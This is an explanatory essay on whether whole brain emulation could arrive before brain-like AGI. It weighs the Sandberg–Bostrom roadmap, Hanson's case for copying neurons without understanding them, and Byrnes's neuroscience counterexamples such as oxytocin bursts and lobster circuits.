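# Could whole brain emulation arrive before brain-like AGI?

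## What are whole brain emulation and brain-like AGI, and what would coming first mean?

Whole brain emulation (WBE), often called uploading, is a proposed technology for running a brain on a computer. A computer model would reproduce a particular brain's parts and their interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet done this for any animal.

Brain-like AGI is a separate proposal that uses the same science. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as smart as humans in most or all kinds of thinking. Brain-like AGI, called neuromorphic AI in older texts, would use the brain's learning algorithms without copying any individual brain. Most people who have written about which would come first expect brain-like AGI, because they think it is simpler and could be built with the knowledge that makes an emulation work. Judging that view requires some care,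 because different writers use "first" for quite different events.

### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

Neurons are the cells that do most of the brain's signalling. A neuron receives signals from other neurons and, if their combined effect is strong enough, fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre. It passes the signal on at contact points called synapses. Synapses vary in strength, and some make the next neuron more likely to fire while others make it less likely. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 170 trillion synapses.

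A connectome is a map of which neurons in a brain connect to which, and through what synapses. Connectomics is the science and technology of making these maps. The usual method is to cut brain tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. The software makes mistakes, so people check and correct its tracings, a slow job called proofreading.

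The map shows the wiring at one moment. It leaves out the update rules, which govern how neurons and synapses change with experience. Those changes produce learning and memory, so a model without the rules keeps the brain's existing memories but cannot learn or form new ones.

### Copying a brain and borrowing its methods

Much of the later writing on emulation builds on *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that grew out of a 2007 workshop. The roadmap takes the word "emulation" from computer science. A simulation reproduces a system's outward behavior, while an emulation also reproduces its internal causal steps.

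Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes under inputs I according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own dynamics F, simulates the original if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Read strictly, these definitions would rule out any copy of a brain, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. They therefore suggest a weaker test, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done.

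Large language models fail this test by a wide margin, and they weren't designed to pass it. They can finish a sentence as a person would, but their internal design is very different from a brain's. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) compares them to airplanes, which fly with jet engines and metal frames rather than feathers and flight muscles. AI of this kind, designed without copying the brain's algorithms, is called de novo AI. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) treats de novo AI, brain-like AGI and emulation as the three main roads to human-level AI. According to Eth, brain-like AGI requires more conceptual understanding of neuroscience, while emulation requires more understanding of its details.

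That difference is like the one between copying a program and writing a new one. Someone can copy a program file from an old computer to a new one and run it without knowing how the program works, as long as the new computer responds correctly to each instruction in the file. Knowing those responses corresponds to component-level understanding, which for a brain means knowing how each neuron and synapse turns inputs into outputs, without knowing what the whole computes. Writing a new program that does the same job takes algorithm-level understanding, which means knowing what a part of the brain computes and by what method, well enough to write it as a program.

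The economist Robin Hanson used an early form of this comparison in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). "One can port software without understanding it," he wrote, provided one understands the language the software is in. This condition matters because nobody has a manual for neurons like the ones engineers have for processors. Much of the dispute over which technology comes first is about whether neuroscientists could write that manual without also working out the brain's methods.

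In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) describes the source code of two kinds of emulation. One based on understanding the brain's components would be an enormous list of neurons, their properties and their connections, recording for example that neuron 782384364 connects to neuron 935783951 through a certain type of synapse. One based on understanding the brain's algorithms would look more like an unusually complicated machine learning project, with readable learning algorithms and variables that have names like "value function". The information specific to the person would be in the parameters, which would be huge, illegible tables of numbers from a scan of their brain. Byrnes is pessimistic about the first kind and more hopeful about the second. But the second kind would already be close to brain-like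 AGI if someone removed the person's parameters and let the algorithms learn from scratch.

The border between the two technologies is blurry. Paul Christiano, commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), described a continuum between copying a brain in detail and studying it for useful principles. Before anyone finished an emulation, growing knowledge could make emulations cheaper to run, let people reproduce particular features of human thought, or contribute to other kinds of AI. Eth places the simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between emulation and brain-like AGI. There are also partial brain emulations, which are working models of some part or aspect of a brain, or the tools to make such models. A model of the retina built from scan data would count, as would a very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron under the broad definition in *A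 case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*.

### Scan, translate, simulate

The 2008 roadmap divides the work into three steps. The first is scanning, which destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, slice it and image the slices finely enough to resolve the parts that matter. The second step, translation, turns the images into a model. Software cleans up distortions and gaps, traces the cells, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates numbers such as the strength of each connection. Programmers then combine the resulting database with a mathematical model of how neurons behave. The third step is to run the result, along with a simulated body and environment, on a computer with enough memory, processing power and internal bandwidth.

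The hardest assumption in the translation step is that one can tell what a neuron does from how it looks when dead. Sandberg and Bostrom made demonstrating this one of their milestones. Schons divides the work differently, putting the recording of activity in living brains alongside wiring and modelling, because the recordings are needed to set the adjustable parameters in the equations. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, splits the problem into scanning, which reads out the state of a particular brain, and "functionalization", which means learning the rules by which neurons compute and change. Even a perfect scan can't be turned into a working emulation without those rules.

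Before starting, the builders would also have to choose a level of detail. The roadmap lists eleven, from a model in which each function of the mind is a block of conventional software down to one that tracks quantum interactions between molecules. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons with changeable synapses. Level 5 adds the electrical state of the cell membrane, with its ion channels and currents, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. Finer models require more computing power and data, but coarser ones require more understanding, since someone has to know what a whole brain region computes before replacing it with a block of code. Up to a point, a project could make up for limited understanding with bigger computers and better microscopes, which is a large part of the appeal of emulation.

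The choice only makes sense if brains have what the roadmap calls scale separation, a level below which the details stop mattering. Computers have it, so an emulator of an old games console can track bits and ignore voltages. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains, like turbulent fluids, lack scale separation. In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would be detailed enough. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that a first emulation might need the states and positions of protein complexes, at levels 8 and 9. The poll is weak evidence because it covered only a small group of enthusiasts and specialists, and the question is still open. The 2026 memo leaves undecided whether a simple model of each neuron is enough or whether one must also model computation in its branches, which would take roughly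 a hundred times as much computing power.

### Three finish lines

Suppose a laboratory announces that it has emulated a human brain. The announcement could mean at least three things, and they are far apart.

A frozen emulation of a generic brain is the easiest kind to achieve. It passes signals but has no update rules, so it cannot learn or form lasting memories. "Generic" means that its builders pooled data from many brains and did not copy any particular individual. The closest match among the roadmap's success criteria is a "functional brain emulation", which only has to show a good range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as waking or deep sleep. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but no longer.

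A generic emulation that learns is a much bigger achievement. The roadmap's version has to show the full range of human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn. It therefore has to reproduce how synapses strengthen and weaken briefly within seconds, change more durably over minutes to hours, and form or disappear over days to weeks. The slower the process, the less scientists know about it. It is also unclear what such an emulation would know when first switched on. If memories sit largely in individual wiring, pooling data from many brains could produce a mind that can learn but initially knows very little.

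When most people hear "uploading", they picture the faithful emulation of a particular person. Under the roadmap's criteria, its activity should resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and it should keep most of the original's memories and skills. An emulated animal should be recognisable to a person who knew the original. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* similarly requires a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales. Small errors in the update rules would matter here. The 2026 memo compares their likely effect to that of chronic drug exposure, which leaves a person recognisable but with altered learning, emotions and personality. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside whether such a copy would be conscious or would be the same person.

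Writers easily confuse these finish lines, but a date forecast for one does not apply to the others. Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, lists changes in wiring due to activity among the requirements for any viable emulation, and expects the first emulations to be generic. The 2026 memo nonetheless describes the endpoint of Schons's forecast as a frozen emulation, and adds that expert dates tend to be for "simulating the brain for a few seconds". This may be a misreading, or the forecast may be vague on the point.

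What counts as whole brain emulation also affects how strong the case for brain-like AGI coming first can be. A laboratory could in principle build a frozen emulation, one that cannot learn, while knowing nothing about how brains learn. Building an emulation that learns requires knowing the rules by which learning changes the brain, at least at the level of its components, and builders of brain-like AGI want knowledge about learning most.

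### Two races

"Before AGI" is also ambiguous, since it can mean before brain-like AGI or before AGI of any kind. Whole brain emulation and brain-like AGI draw on the same neuroscience, so a discovery that helps one may help the other more. Which of these comes first depends decisively on how well researchers understand the brain. AGI of any kind includes de novo AI, which has its own methods and funding and could arrive first without any further discoveries about neurons.

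Hanson's 1994 scenario compared emulation with human-level AI of any kind. He imagined that human-level software would prove very hard to write, that computers would become powerful enough anyway, and that people would port brains because they could not design minds. Eth distinguishes emulation from brain-like AGI and worries that work towards emulation might produce brain-like AGI instead. Emulation could arrive before brain-like AGI but after another kind of AGI. For example, a descendant of today's language models might become AGI and then do the remaining neuroscience. Few of the people who care about the order would then say that emulation had come first.

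They care mainly because of motives. A faithful emulation of a person would start with that person's motives, including whatever compassion and sense of fairness the person had, whereas the builders of any other AGI would have to put good motives in. Eth, following an argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, ranks brain-like AGI as the most dangerous of the three: it would be messier than de novo AI, and so harder to give chosen values, and it would lack the human values that come with a copied person. Whether getting emulations first would be safer is also disputed, but the hope that it would be depends on reaching the most demanding of the finish lines. Good motives would matter little in a frozen emulation that stays coherent for a minute, and a generic emulation would have human motives only if its builders had also correctly copied the parts of the brain that produce them.

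## Why would work on emulation lead to brain-like AGI first?

Spelled out, the usual argument for expecting brain-like AGI first has five premises:

1. Nobody can make a working emulation without algorithm-level understanding of the brain.
2. That understanding is enough, or nearly enough, for brain-like AGI.
3. Brain-like AGI needs less besides. Its builders don't have to scan anyone's brain or reproduce anyone's personality.
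4. The understanding spreads beyond the people trying to make emulations.
5. Someone uses it to build brain-like AGI before anyone finishes an emulation.

"Working" has to mean an emulation that learns, because a frozen one might get by with much less understanding.

### Which premises could fail

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Robin Hanson rejects it and thinks component-level understanding is enough. If he is right, a team could scan a brain, fit a model to each type of neuron, and run a mind that learns, even if nobody on the team understood how it learns. The team would then have no algorithm-level understanding to pass on to AI companies. The clearest refutation of the premise would be an emulated animal that learns new things as the real animal does, made by people who can't explain how. Nobody has done this or shown that it's impossible.

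The second premise is close to true by definition, since someone with algorithm-level understanding of the whole brain would have most of a program for general intelligence. They might still lack a good starting point, though. Babies' brains have a lot of structure at birth, and if human abilities depend heavily on it, the right learning rules running on randomly connected neurons might not learn much. The premise would be false if researchers wrote out the brain's learning algorithms, confirmed that real tissue follows them, ran them with plenty of computing power and experience, and still got nothing like general intelligence.

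Brain-like AGI looks easier than emulation partly because its builders could leave out much of the brain. Steven Byrnes thinks that a few large regions, including the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), run general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of special-purpose circuits for things like hunger and social instincts. A faithful emulation needs both. Someone building AGI could copy the learning algorithms and replace the rest with reward signals of their own. The result would still be AGI, though Byrnes worries that it might have terrible motives.

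Emulation does have one advantage: an emulated adult would start with everything the adult had learned, while a brain-like AGI would have to learn from scratch. If educating the AGI took longer or cost more than scanning and rebuilding a brain, the third premise would be in doubt. But it seems unlikely to, since companies already train enormous neural networks and nobody has yet mapped the wiring of a whole human brain.

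The last two premises are about what people would do. The fourth would be false if a project kept its discoveries secret until the emulation was running. Byrnes grants that emulation could come first if someone had a giant, perfectly secret project and unlimited time. The fifth would be false if governments enforced a ban on brain-like AGI, or if de novo AI advanced so fast that nobody had a reason to use the brain's methods.

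Otherwise the fifth premise looks fairly safe, because people are already trying. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives the example of Flourish, a company with 500 million dollars in funding. One of its neuroscientists has described gathering brain data at several scales to support "the discovery of the core algorithm". Astera Neuro has a similar plan and funding. Some people who want emulations also hope to reuse what they learn from them. Schons describes emulations as a tool for studying nature's solutions to computing problems to use elsewhere.

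### How spillover turned from a benefit into a worry

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed the spread of ideas from emulation into AI as a benefit of emulation research, saying that engineers could use partial results in pattern recognition, AI and brain-computer interfaces. People who worried about AI also tended to like the idea of emulation. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reported an informal poll of a workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority of participants thought that emulation would allow a safer route to AGI.

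That hope depends on emulation arriving first. Two years later, the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, published a report on a two-day workshop that followed the 2011 Summit. According to the report, neuromorphic AI would probably come before whole brain emulation, and advancing emulation technology would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner.

On LessWrong, a discussion forum, readers of the report debated the reasoning. One accepted that simulated neurons would come before simulated brains, but argued that getting from neurons to brain-like AI might be about as hard as getting from transistors to ordinary AI. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for making intelligence, that the brain shows one way to put them together, and that some of its subsystems are simple enough to simulate early. The first reader's objection is a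 good one against the view that component-level understanding leads straight to brain-like AGI. It is weaker against the argument from five premises, because in that argument emulation requires algorithm-level understanding too, so people working on emulation would already have done the hard part.

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom said he thought a crude emulation, with "a distorted human-ish mind", would come before a faithful one. Even before the crude one, he thought, researchers' efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI".

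His reasons differ somewhat from those above. In the same article he wrote that emulation would require very sophisticated technology but no deep new theoretical breakthrough, which sounds closer to Hanson's view than to the first premise. He stressed that the builders of neuromorphic AI might need only a few more basic principles. Scientists already knew that the brain is a neural network, that it learns through reinforcement (repeating what brings reward) and that it handles perception in a hierarchy of stages. Emulation research could reveal the remaining principles even if emulation itself didn't need them. Bostrom's prediction could therefore come true even if the first premise is false, but it relies on a guess, since nobody knows how many principles are missing.

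Eth took up Bostrom's worry in 2017, and Byrnes later tied it more closely to what emulation requires. In 2021 Byrnes argued that studying neurons alone wouldn't let people understand them as completely as engineers understand processors, because some of what neurons do may be too subtle for anyone to measure or model without already knowing that it mattered. He thought that in practice people could make up for these gaps only by knowing what the neurons were for. In 2023 he concluded that once people understand the brain well enough to emulate it, they will also understand it well enough to build AGI without emulation, and that someone will probably build that AGI before an emulation.

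These writers' views aren't independent. Much of the strategy work that the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did around 2011 went into Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Eth was following Bostrom, and Byrnes cites the 2011 workshop. When a LessWrong user asked for a good technical overview of why emulation should be harder than neuromorphic AGI, Byrnes answered that he hadn't seen one and would like to read one too. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence, and the case depends largely on how good their arguments are.

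### How would anyone check a copied hippocampus?

One of those arguments comes from Randal Koene, a computational neuroscientist and leading supporter of emulation who coined the term "whole brain emulation". He used to put more emphasis on how little an emulation's builders would have to understand. The idea was that if they knew how the underlying mechanisms worked and scanned enough detail, they could put the mechanisms together and get a working brain. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quoted in 2021, Koene called this "a bit naïve". It assumes that the builders collect the right data correctly, know how to turn it into model parameters, and have chosen the right model. They would have to test each of these assumptions.

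Koene's example is the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need for forming new memories. Suppose a team has built a model of one from a scan of Steve's brain. Before they can check whether it matches Steve's hippocampus, they have to check whether it works like a human hippocampus at all, which requires a fairly good understanding of how a human hippocampus works. Koene still thinks they can leave a great deal about Steve unexplained, because the scan would supply the details specific to him. But they would need to know a lot about human brains in general to build a working emulation of him.

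The first model of a brain region will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, and a list of neurons and connections gives little hint of where. If activity in the model dies away, or spreads as it does in an epileptic seizure, the cause could be a badly traced fibre, a poor estimate of synaptic strength or a missing chemical signal. Someone who knows what the region is supposed to do has a better chance of finding the mistake, so this knowledge is useful well before researchers test the finished emulation.

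It's less clear that this amounts to algorithm-level understanding. The team could treat the hippocampus as a black box, give the model the same inputs as living tissue and compare the outputs. They would need a big catalogue of how a healthy hippocampus responds, but they wouldn't need to know why. For a frozen emulation, a few minutes of recordings might be enough.

To test an emulation that learns, the team would have to follow real tissue for days or weeks while experience changed it. That would be difficult in a mouse and perhaps impossible in a person. According to the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, single-cell recordings of human brains are expected to stay out of reach, probably permanently, for physical and ethical reasons. Black-box testing would therefore be weakest for human emulations that learn, which are the ones the argument is about. Koene's point makes the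 first premise more likely but doesn't prove it.

The obvious way around the shortage of human data is to practise on animals. A team could start with a fly, then a mouse, then a monkey, and check each emulation against the living animal. By the time they reached humans, they would have methods they trusted, but they would also have a working mouse emulation that other people might find uses for.

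### Parts of a brain before a whole one

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) argues that research can't jump from nothing to a whole brain without stepping stones like the mouse. A team would make such a jump if, for example, it spent 95 per cent of its effort designing and building a scanner, with no brain data to show for it, and then got all the data at once. This is unlikely because some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others. Brain regions vary in depth, cell types vary in how common they are, and the processes that matter take anywhere from milliseconds to days. Every scanning method also gives up something, such as coverage, speed or resolution. Researchers will probably get the easy parts first and may wait years for the rest.

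In the meantime they would have partial emulations and the tools to make more. The essay's author expects AI researchers to build on these, since their job is to find applications for pieces of intelligence. In a discussion of the essay, the author suggested that while one team worked its way up from emulating mice to emulating humans, another could take the emulated mouse cortex, or rebuild it by similar methods, then make it many times larger and train it with machine learning. The second team might do this without ever learning how a cortex works.

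The essay's argument from partial emulations doesn't depend on Koene's reason for thinking that emulators would have to understand the brain. It suggests that brain-like AGI could come first even if they didn't, provided that somebody could reuse a part without understanding it.

The essay also considers a team that tries to avoid the problem by following a "copy only" rule. The team would extract no algorithms and make no accurate models of small pieces, and if the full copy failed, it would disband without sharing anything. The plan would at least be coherent if the team had a scanner that recorded every atom. The author doesn't believe it would work in practice, but admits to asserting this "without much argument". The author's main evidence is that people who defend emulation as feasible usually propose shortcuts that depart from pure copying, such as using machine learning to fill gaps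 in the data or testing methods on small models.

Even a perfect copying machine wouldn't ensure that emulation came first, because anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a small chunk of cortex, and could probably have done so some time earlier. The author considers it "somewhat implausible" that a single well-funded project could go all the way to an emulation without leaks. The work would take many years, staff would move on to other jobs, and outsiders would benefit from just learning that something was possible.

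These arguments make a persuasive case that partial emulations will come before whole ones, but a less persuasive case that partial emulations will be enough for AGI. Nobody could scale up a simulation of one neuron, which the essay counts as a partial emulation, into a general intelligence without knowing how to connect the copies. A patch of cortex that learns is a better candidate, particularly if Byrnes is right that the whole cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm. In response to this sort of doubt, the essay argues that intelligence and humanness are unlikely to be so tightly coupled that a project makes either nothing useful or something that is basically a person. That's plausible, but it's an intuition. The essay also acknowledges that partial emulations may be much harder for others to exploit than its author thinks.

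One critic objected that a neuron-by-neuron emulation might teach AI researchers very little, because they can already read every number inside a language model and still struggle to explain how it works. This is a fair objection to extracting algorithms from an emulation, but it doesn't apply to a team that enlarges the emulated cortex and trains it without understanding it.

History doesn't settle whether work on emulation would lead to brain-like AGI first. The author's impression is that few ideas have passed from neuroscience into AI so far, and the author explains this by saying that brain emulation is hard and hasn't produced much worth using. If that is right, as it may well be, the lack of spillover isn't evidence against the argument. There is also no past case of a partial emulation turning into powerful AI to support it.

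### The order as an inequality

The argument combines several dates and delays, which are easier to keep apart with symbols. Let U be the date when researchers understand the brain's algorithms well enough for an emulation that learns. Let a be the time from then until someone has brain-like AGI, which therefore arrives at U + a. Let S be the date when someone has an adequate scan of a human brain. If emulation needs both the understanding and the scan, its builders can't put the two together until the later of the two dates, max(U, S). They then need some further time, v, to build the emulation, test it and correct it until they have good reason to believe that it works. Emulation comes first only if

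max(U, S) + v < U + a.

Subtracting U from both sides gives

max(0, S − U) + v < a.

The first term is the time that the builders spend waiting for a scan after they understand the algorithms. If they already have one, the wait is zero and the condition becomes v < a. This means that turning the understanding and the scan into a validated emulation has to take less time than turning the understanding alone into AGI. If the scan comes later, the wait adds to the time emulation takes. Better scanners can shorten the wait to zero but no further. The year in which U falls doesn't matter in itself, so slower progress on the brain's algorithms would help emulation only by allowing more time to improve the scanners.

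Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in 2023 without using these symbols. He wrote that even if complete human connectomes were available first, emulation wouldn't arrive before brain-like AGI, though the two might arrive at nearly the same time. He also suggested reasons why v could be years long. The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may be quite different from the way neurons run them. People building brain-like AGI could use the version that suits the chip, while people building emulations would have to translate a person's existing memories into it, perhaps with losses. An adult brain has also spent decades learning to control one body, and it might adapt badly to another.

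Until researchers understand the brain fairly well, they can't be sure what a scan has to record to count as "adequate" under the definition of S. A scan of the wiring might miss something that the emulation needs. Some people think, for example, that animals store memories mostly in the activity of genes inside neurons. Byrnes believes they're wrong but thinks a much weaker version of the idea could be true. Any scan before U would therefore be risky, and since scanning destroys the brain, researchers couldn't rescan the same person to get what they had missed.

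The other delay, a, depends on how far the understanding spreads, how quickly people act on it, and how much training costs. Secrecy would lengthen it. Byrnes thought that after a near tie, very good secrecy and some luck might allow a few years in which emulations were the only AGI.

But a could also be negative. Researchers may understand most of the brain's algorithms long before they understand the last few. Builders of brain-like AGI could fill the gaps with artificial components, while emulators would have to wait for the real ones. Brain-like AGI would then arrive before U. The same would happen if someone scaled up a partial emulation without understanding it. In either case emulation would arrive later, even with a scan ready in advance, because v can't be negative.

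The inequality applies only if emulation depends on U. If Hanson is right that component-level understanding is enough, U drops out of the left-hand side. Emulation then arrives at max(C, S) + v, where C is the date when neuroscientists understand neurons and synapses well enough to model them, including the rules by which they change. If C and S both came decades before U, emulation could come first even if validation took many years.

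## Can a brain be copied without understanding how it works?

In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a future economy of emulated people, Robin Hanson argues that anyone who understands brain cells well enough will be able to emulate a brain, even without understanding the brain as a whole. If he's right, the first premise is false.

### Why signals should be easy to pick out

Besides signalling, a living neuron makes proteins, burns sugar and repairs its membrane, and building a model that tracked all of this would be hopeless. In a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Hanson explains why he expects a model won't have to. Brains evolved to process signals robustly and efficiently, so the physical variables that carry signals should be fairly isolated from the far more numerous variables that don't. If a neuron's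 firing depended on every detail of its other processes, thought would go wrong whenever those details changed. Most signals also seem to be spikes, which are easy to tell apart from everything else in the cell.

One can write this in the same form as Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation. Split the state of a neuron into s, the variables that carry or affect signals, and r, everything else. Hanson expects that, to a good approximation,

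s(t+1) = f(s(t), I(t)),

where I(t) is the input from outside the cell. The housekeeping, r, drops out, and s is small enough to measure. Someone who knows f for each type of cell, and can read s from a scan, can run the cell forward in time. Hanson adds that the signal processing of a brain is the sum of the signal processing of its cells. Anyone who can emulate the cells can therefore emulate the brain, at a proportionally larger cost.

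His evidence is that artificial ears and eyes work. A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged part of the inner ear and stimulates the auditory nerve with electrodes. Its designers had to know what sort of signal the nerve carries, but not how the brain interprets that signal as speech.

Cochlear implants are good evidence that signals are separable, at least at the edge of the brain. They are weaker evidence that one can replace a part without knowing what it does, because their designers knew what an ear is for. The designers could ask patients whether they understood a sentence and adjust the device if they didn't. An engineer replacing a patch of cortex would have no such obvious target.

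Still, the general argument is hard to dismiss. Cells are small, made of ordinary atoms, and limited in complexity. Hanson concludes that emulating their signal processing is "a matter of when, not if". If progress continues at the pace of the last few centuries, he expects people to understand the signalling of brain cells in great detail "within a millennium at the most".

### Two programs and what a programmer could do with them

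The source code of Hanson's sort of emulation would be the enormous list of numbered neurons and synapses described earlier, whereas Byrnes's sort would be a readable program. If the emulated person never got hungry, a programmer with the readable program could look for the variable that tracks hunger and see what was setting it. With the list, the fault could be in any of billions of entries, and no label would show which ones relate to hunger.

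An emulation that nobody understands would have advantages too. Byrnes imagines an uninterpretable "binary blob" that perfectly simulates a smart, kind adult and mostly breaks if anyone tampers with it. People could run many fast copies and give them plenty of time to work out how to make AI safe. If the code were readable, someone could train a new version with ten times as many cortical neurons and replace its innate drives with a drive to maximise a company's share price. Byrnes would therefore like Hanson to be right, but he doesn't believe that anyone can make the blob.

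Both approaches would start with a map of a human brain's wiring and as much other data as possible. In Hanson's approach, researchers would then measure how neurons respond until they could predict how each type of neuron behaves. In Byrnes's, they would figure out how the brain works, then go back for any data the scan had missed.

### Signals in unexpected places

Byrnes wrote his post in reply to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue about an emulation plan proposed by the researcher known as Davidad. Most of Byrnes's examples are mechanisms that a team could easily leave out of its models if it didn't know to look for them.

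One example is how a nursing mother releases milk. During suckling, oxytocin neurons in her hypothalamus fire together in a short burst every few minutes, and each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng takes almost thirty pages of his book on the hypothalamus to describe how his group and others worked out what makes the cells fire together. No synapses or electrical junctions linked them. Oxytocin was present in that part of the brain, but it wasn't coming from synapses, and spikes didn't seem to control its release. Researchers needed another twenty years to solve these puzzles after experiments had raised them.

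Leng's 2008 computer model finally reproduced the bursts. In the model, the neurons release oxytocin and endocannabinoids (the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals) from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. The chemicals drift through the surrounding tissue to other cells. Even a perfect map of the synapses would have shown no connections between these neurons.

Byrnes points out that the job is much easier for someone who knows what the cells are for. That person can write a program that releases a pulse of oxytocin every few minutes during suckling, and leave out the dendrites. Working up from the cells took decades, even though these neurons were unusually easy to study and the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they wanted to reproduce.

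Chemical signals like oxytocin act by attaching to proteins called receptors. Ionotropic receptors immediately change the flow of ions into the cell and are fairly easy to model. Metabotropic receptors instead start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell, which can have almost any effect over almost any length of time. The reactions might change learning at the cell's synapses, turn genes on or off, or raise the production of another signalling chemical. A scan showing which receptors a neuron has would therefore not be enough to predict their effects. Researchers would presumably have to trace the reactions by experiment in every type of neuron that has metabotropic receptors. Byrnes thinks this would be very hard, though he says he isn't an expert on these receptors.

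Some of the delays last hours. Animals learn to avoid a food if they feel sick several hours after eating it, so something in the brain has to connect the two events. Adaikkan and Rosenblum described a likely mechanism in 2015. When an animal tastes something new, two molecular processes start in neurons of its insular cortex 15 to 30 minutes later. One ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. While they last, they presumably let nausea affect what the animal learns about the taste.

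Researchers who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds could run thousands of trials on it in a day, but the results might make no sense. To test for the effects of something that happened eight hours earlier, they could run only three trials a day. Byrnes grants that losing taste aversion in an emulation would matter little. But he suspects that ordinary thought relies on similar mechanisms, since it seems easier to recall an idea from three hours ago than one that hasn't come to mind since yesterday. This is a guess, and although he remembered reading about a possible mechanism, he couldn't find the paper.

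Neurons can also change their behaviour permanently by changing which genes are active, and Byrnes doubts that an emulation could ignore these changes. Gene activity in other cells can affect behaviour too. In the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the part of the hypothalamus that tracks the time of day, support cells called astrocytes have daily cycles of gene activity that influence when an animal moves around.

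In the equation, each of these examples moves something from r to s, or adds an input to I that doesn't arrive through a synapse. If modellers leave out part of s, the same measured state and inputs will produce different results on different occasions, which will look like noise. Because real neurons are also noisy, the modellers could easily accept a model that ignored something important, particularly if they only required its errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise.

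As with Koene's copied hippocampus, the makers of a simulation might discover a problem only when the whole simulation misbehaved, and not know which omission had caused it. This is the core of Byrnes's reply to Hanson. Until a simulation reproduces the right high-level behaviour, its makers have "a bad model and no clue how to fix it". If they understood the part they were copying, they could work out whether a missing detail mattered and look for a way around it. For example, someone who knew that the suprachiasmatic nucleus was a clock could replace its gene cycles with a few lines of code, while someone who didn't would have to simulate the genes accurately.

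### Thirty neurons in a lobster

Byrnes is least sure about his most striking example, which he takes from the book *The Idea of the Brain* and says he hasn't checked. Lobsters and other crustaceans have a circuit of about thirty neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, which produces the rhythms that move the stomach, and scientists know how it is wired. In 1980 the neuroscientist Allen Selverston published a much-discussed article asking whether such circuits could be understood at all. According to the book, after decades of recording, cell biology and computer modelling, Eve Marder's research group still can't fully explain how even some small parts of the system work. The same neuron can behave very differently in different animals, and a cell can change its composition and function over time.

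The difficulty of fully explaining thirty lobster neurons is weaker evidence against copying a human brain's 86 billion than it first appears, because the excerpt doesn't distinguish explaining neurons from reproducing what they do. Hanson only needs to reproduce it. A model lobster stomach that kept the right rhythm under all conditions would satisfy him even if nobody could say why it worked. The oxytocin neurons are better evidence on this point, because Byrnes is fairly sure that it took twenty years to get a model to reproduce their bursts at all.

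Variation between animals could make copying easier or harder. Lobsters with quite different neurons all digest their food, so the rhythm must tolerate a wide range of cells, and rough measurements might be enough to copy it. But the cells in each animal may have adjusted to one another. If so, measuring one neuron in one lobster and its neighbour in another could give a combination that doesn't work. A generic human emulation built by pooling data from many brains would face the same risk.

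The book also describes a 2017 wiring map of the circuit that flies use to detect motion. The map showed which synapses excite and which inhibit, but it didn't settle which of two rival models of motion detection was correct. Byrnes takes this as further evidence that bottom-up modelling is hard. It could also mildly support Hanson, since people can know a great deal about a circuit's components while its algorithm remains in dispute. Copying a brain without understanding it would require such knowledge of components on a much larger scale. Nobody has successfully copied even the 302-neuron nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, another of Byrnes's examples.

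### Is copying impossible, or just slower?

None of these cases shows that copying is impossible. Scientists found the mechanisms by experimenting on cells, and they can presumably find others the same way. Leng's model is in one sense a success for Hanson's approach, because it starts from the cells and produces the bursts.

Someone who agreed with Hanson could conclude that scans must record more than wiring. One participant in the dialogue about Davidad's plan thought the main obstacle was "barcoding" the proteins in cell membranes, which means labelling them so that a scan can tell them apart. These proteins include the receptors and ion channels that determine much of how a neuron responds. Researchers already have atlases of gene activity for the cell types of the mouse cortex, so measuring more than wiring isn't far-fetched.

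*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* considers an argument similar to Hanson's, that builders can ignore most of the detail in cells because only the structure that processes information matters. The author agrees that nobody has to simulate every protein and fat molecule, but notes that many other details do affect signalling. The author asks how a team would capture, for example, the effects of a neuron's membrane changing shape, or of gene activity that, over hours, changes the cell's millisecond-scale responses. Nobody yet knows how hard this would be.

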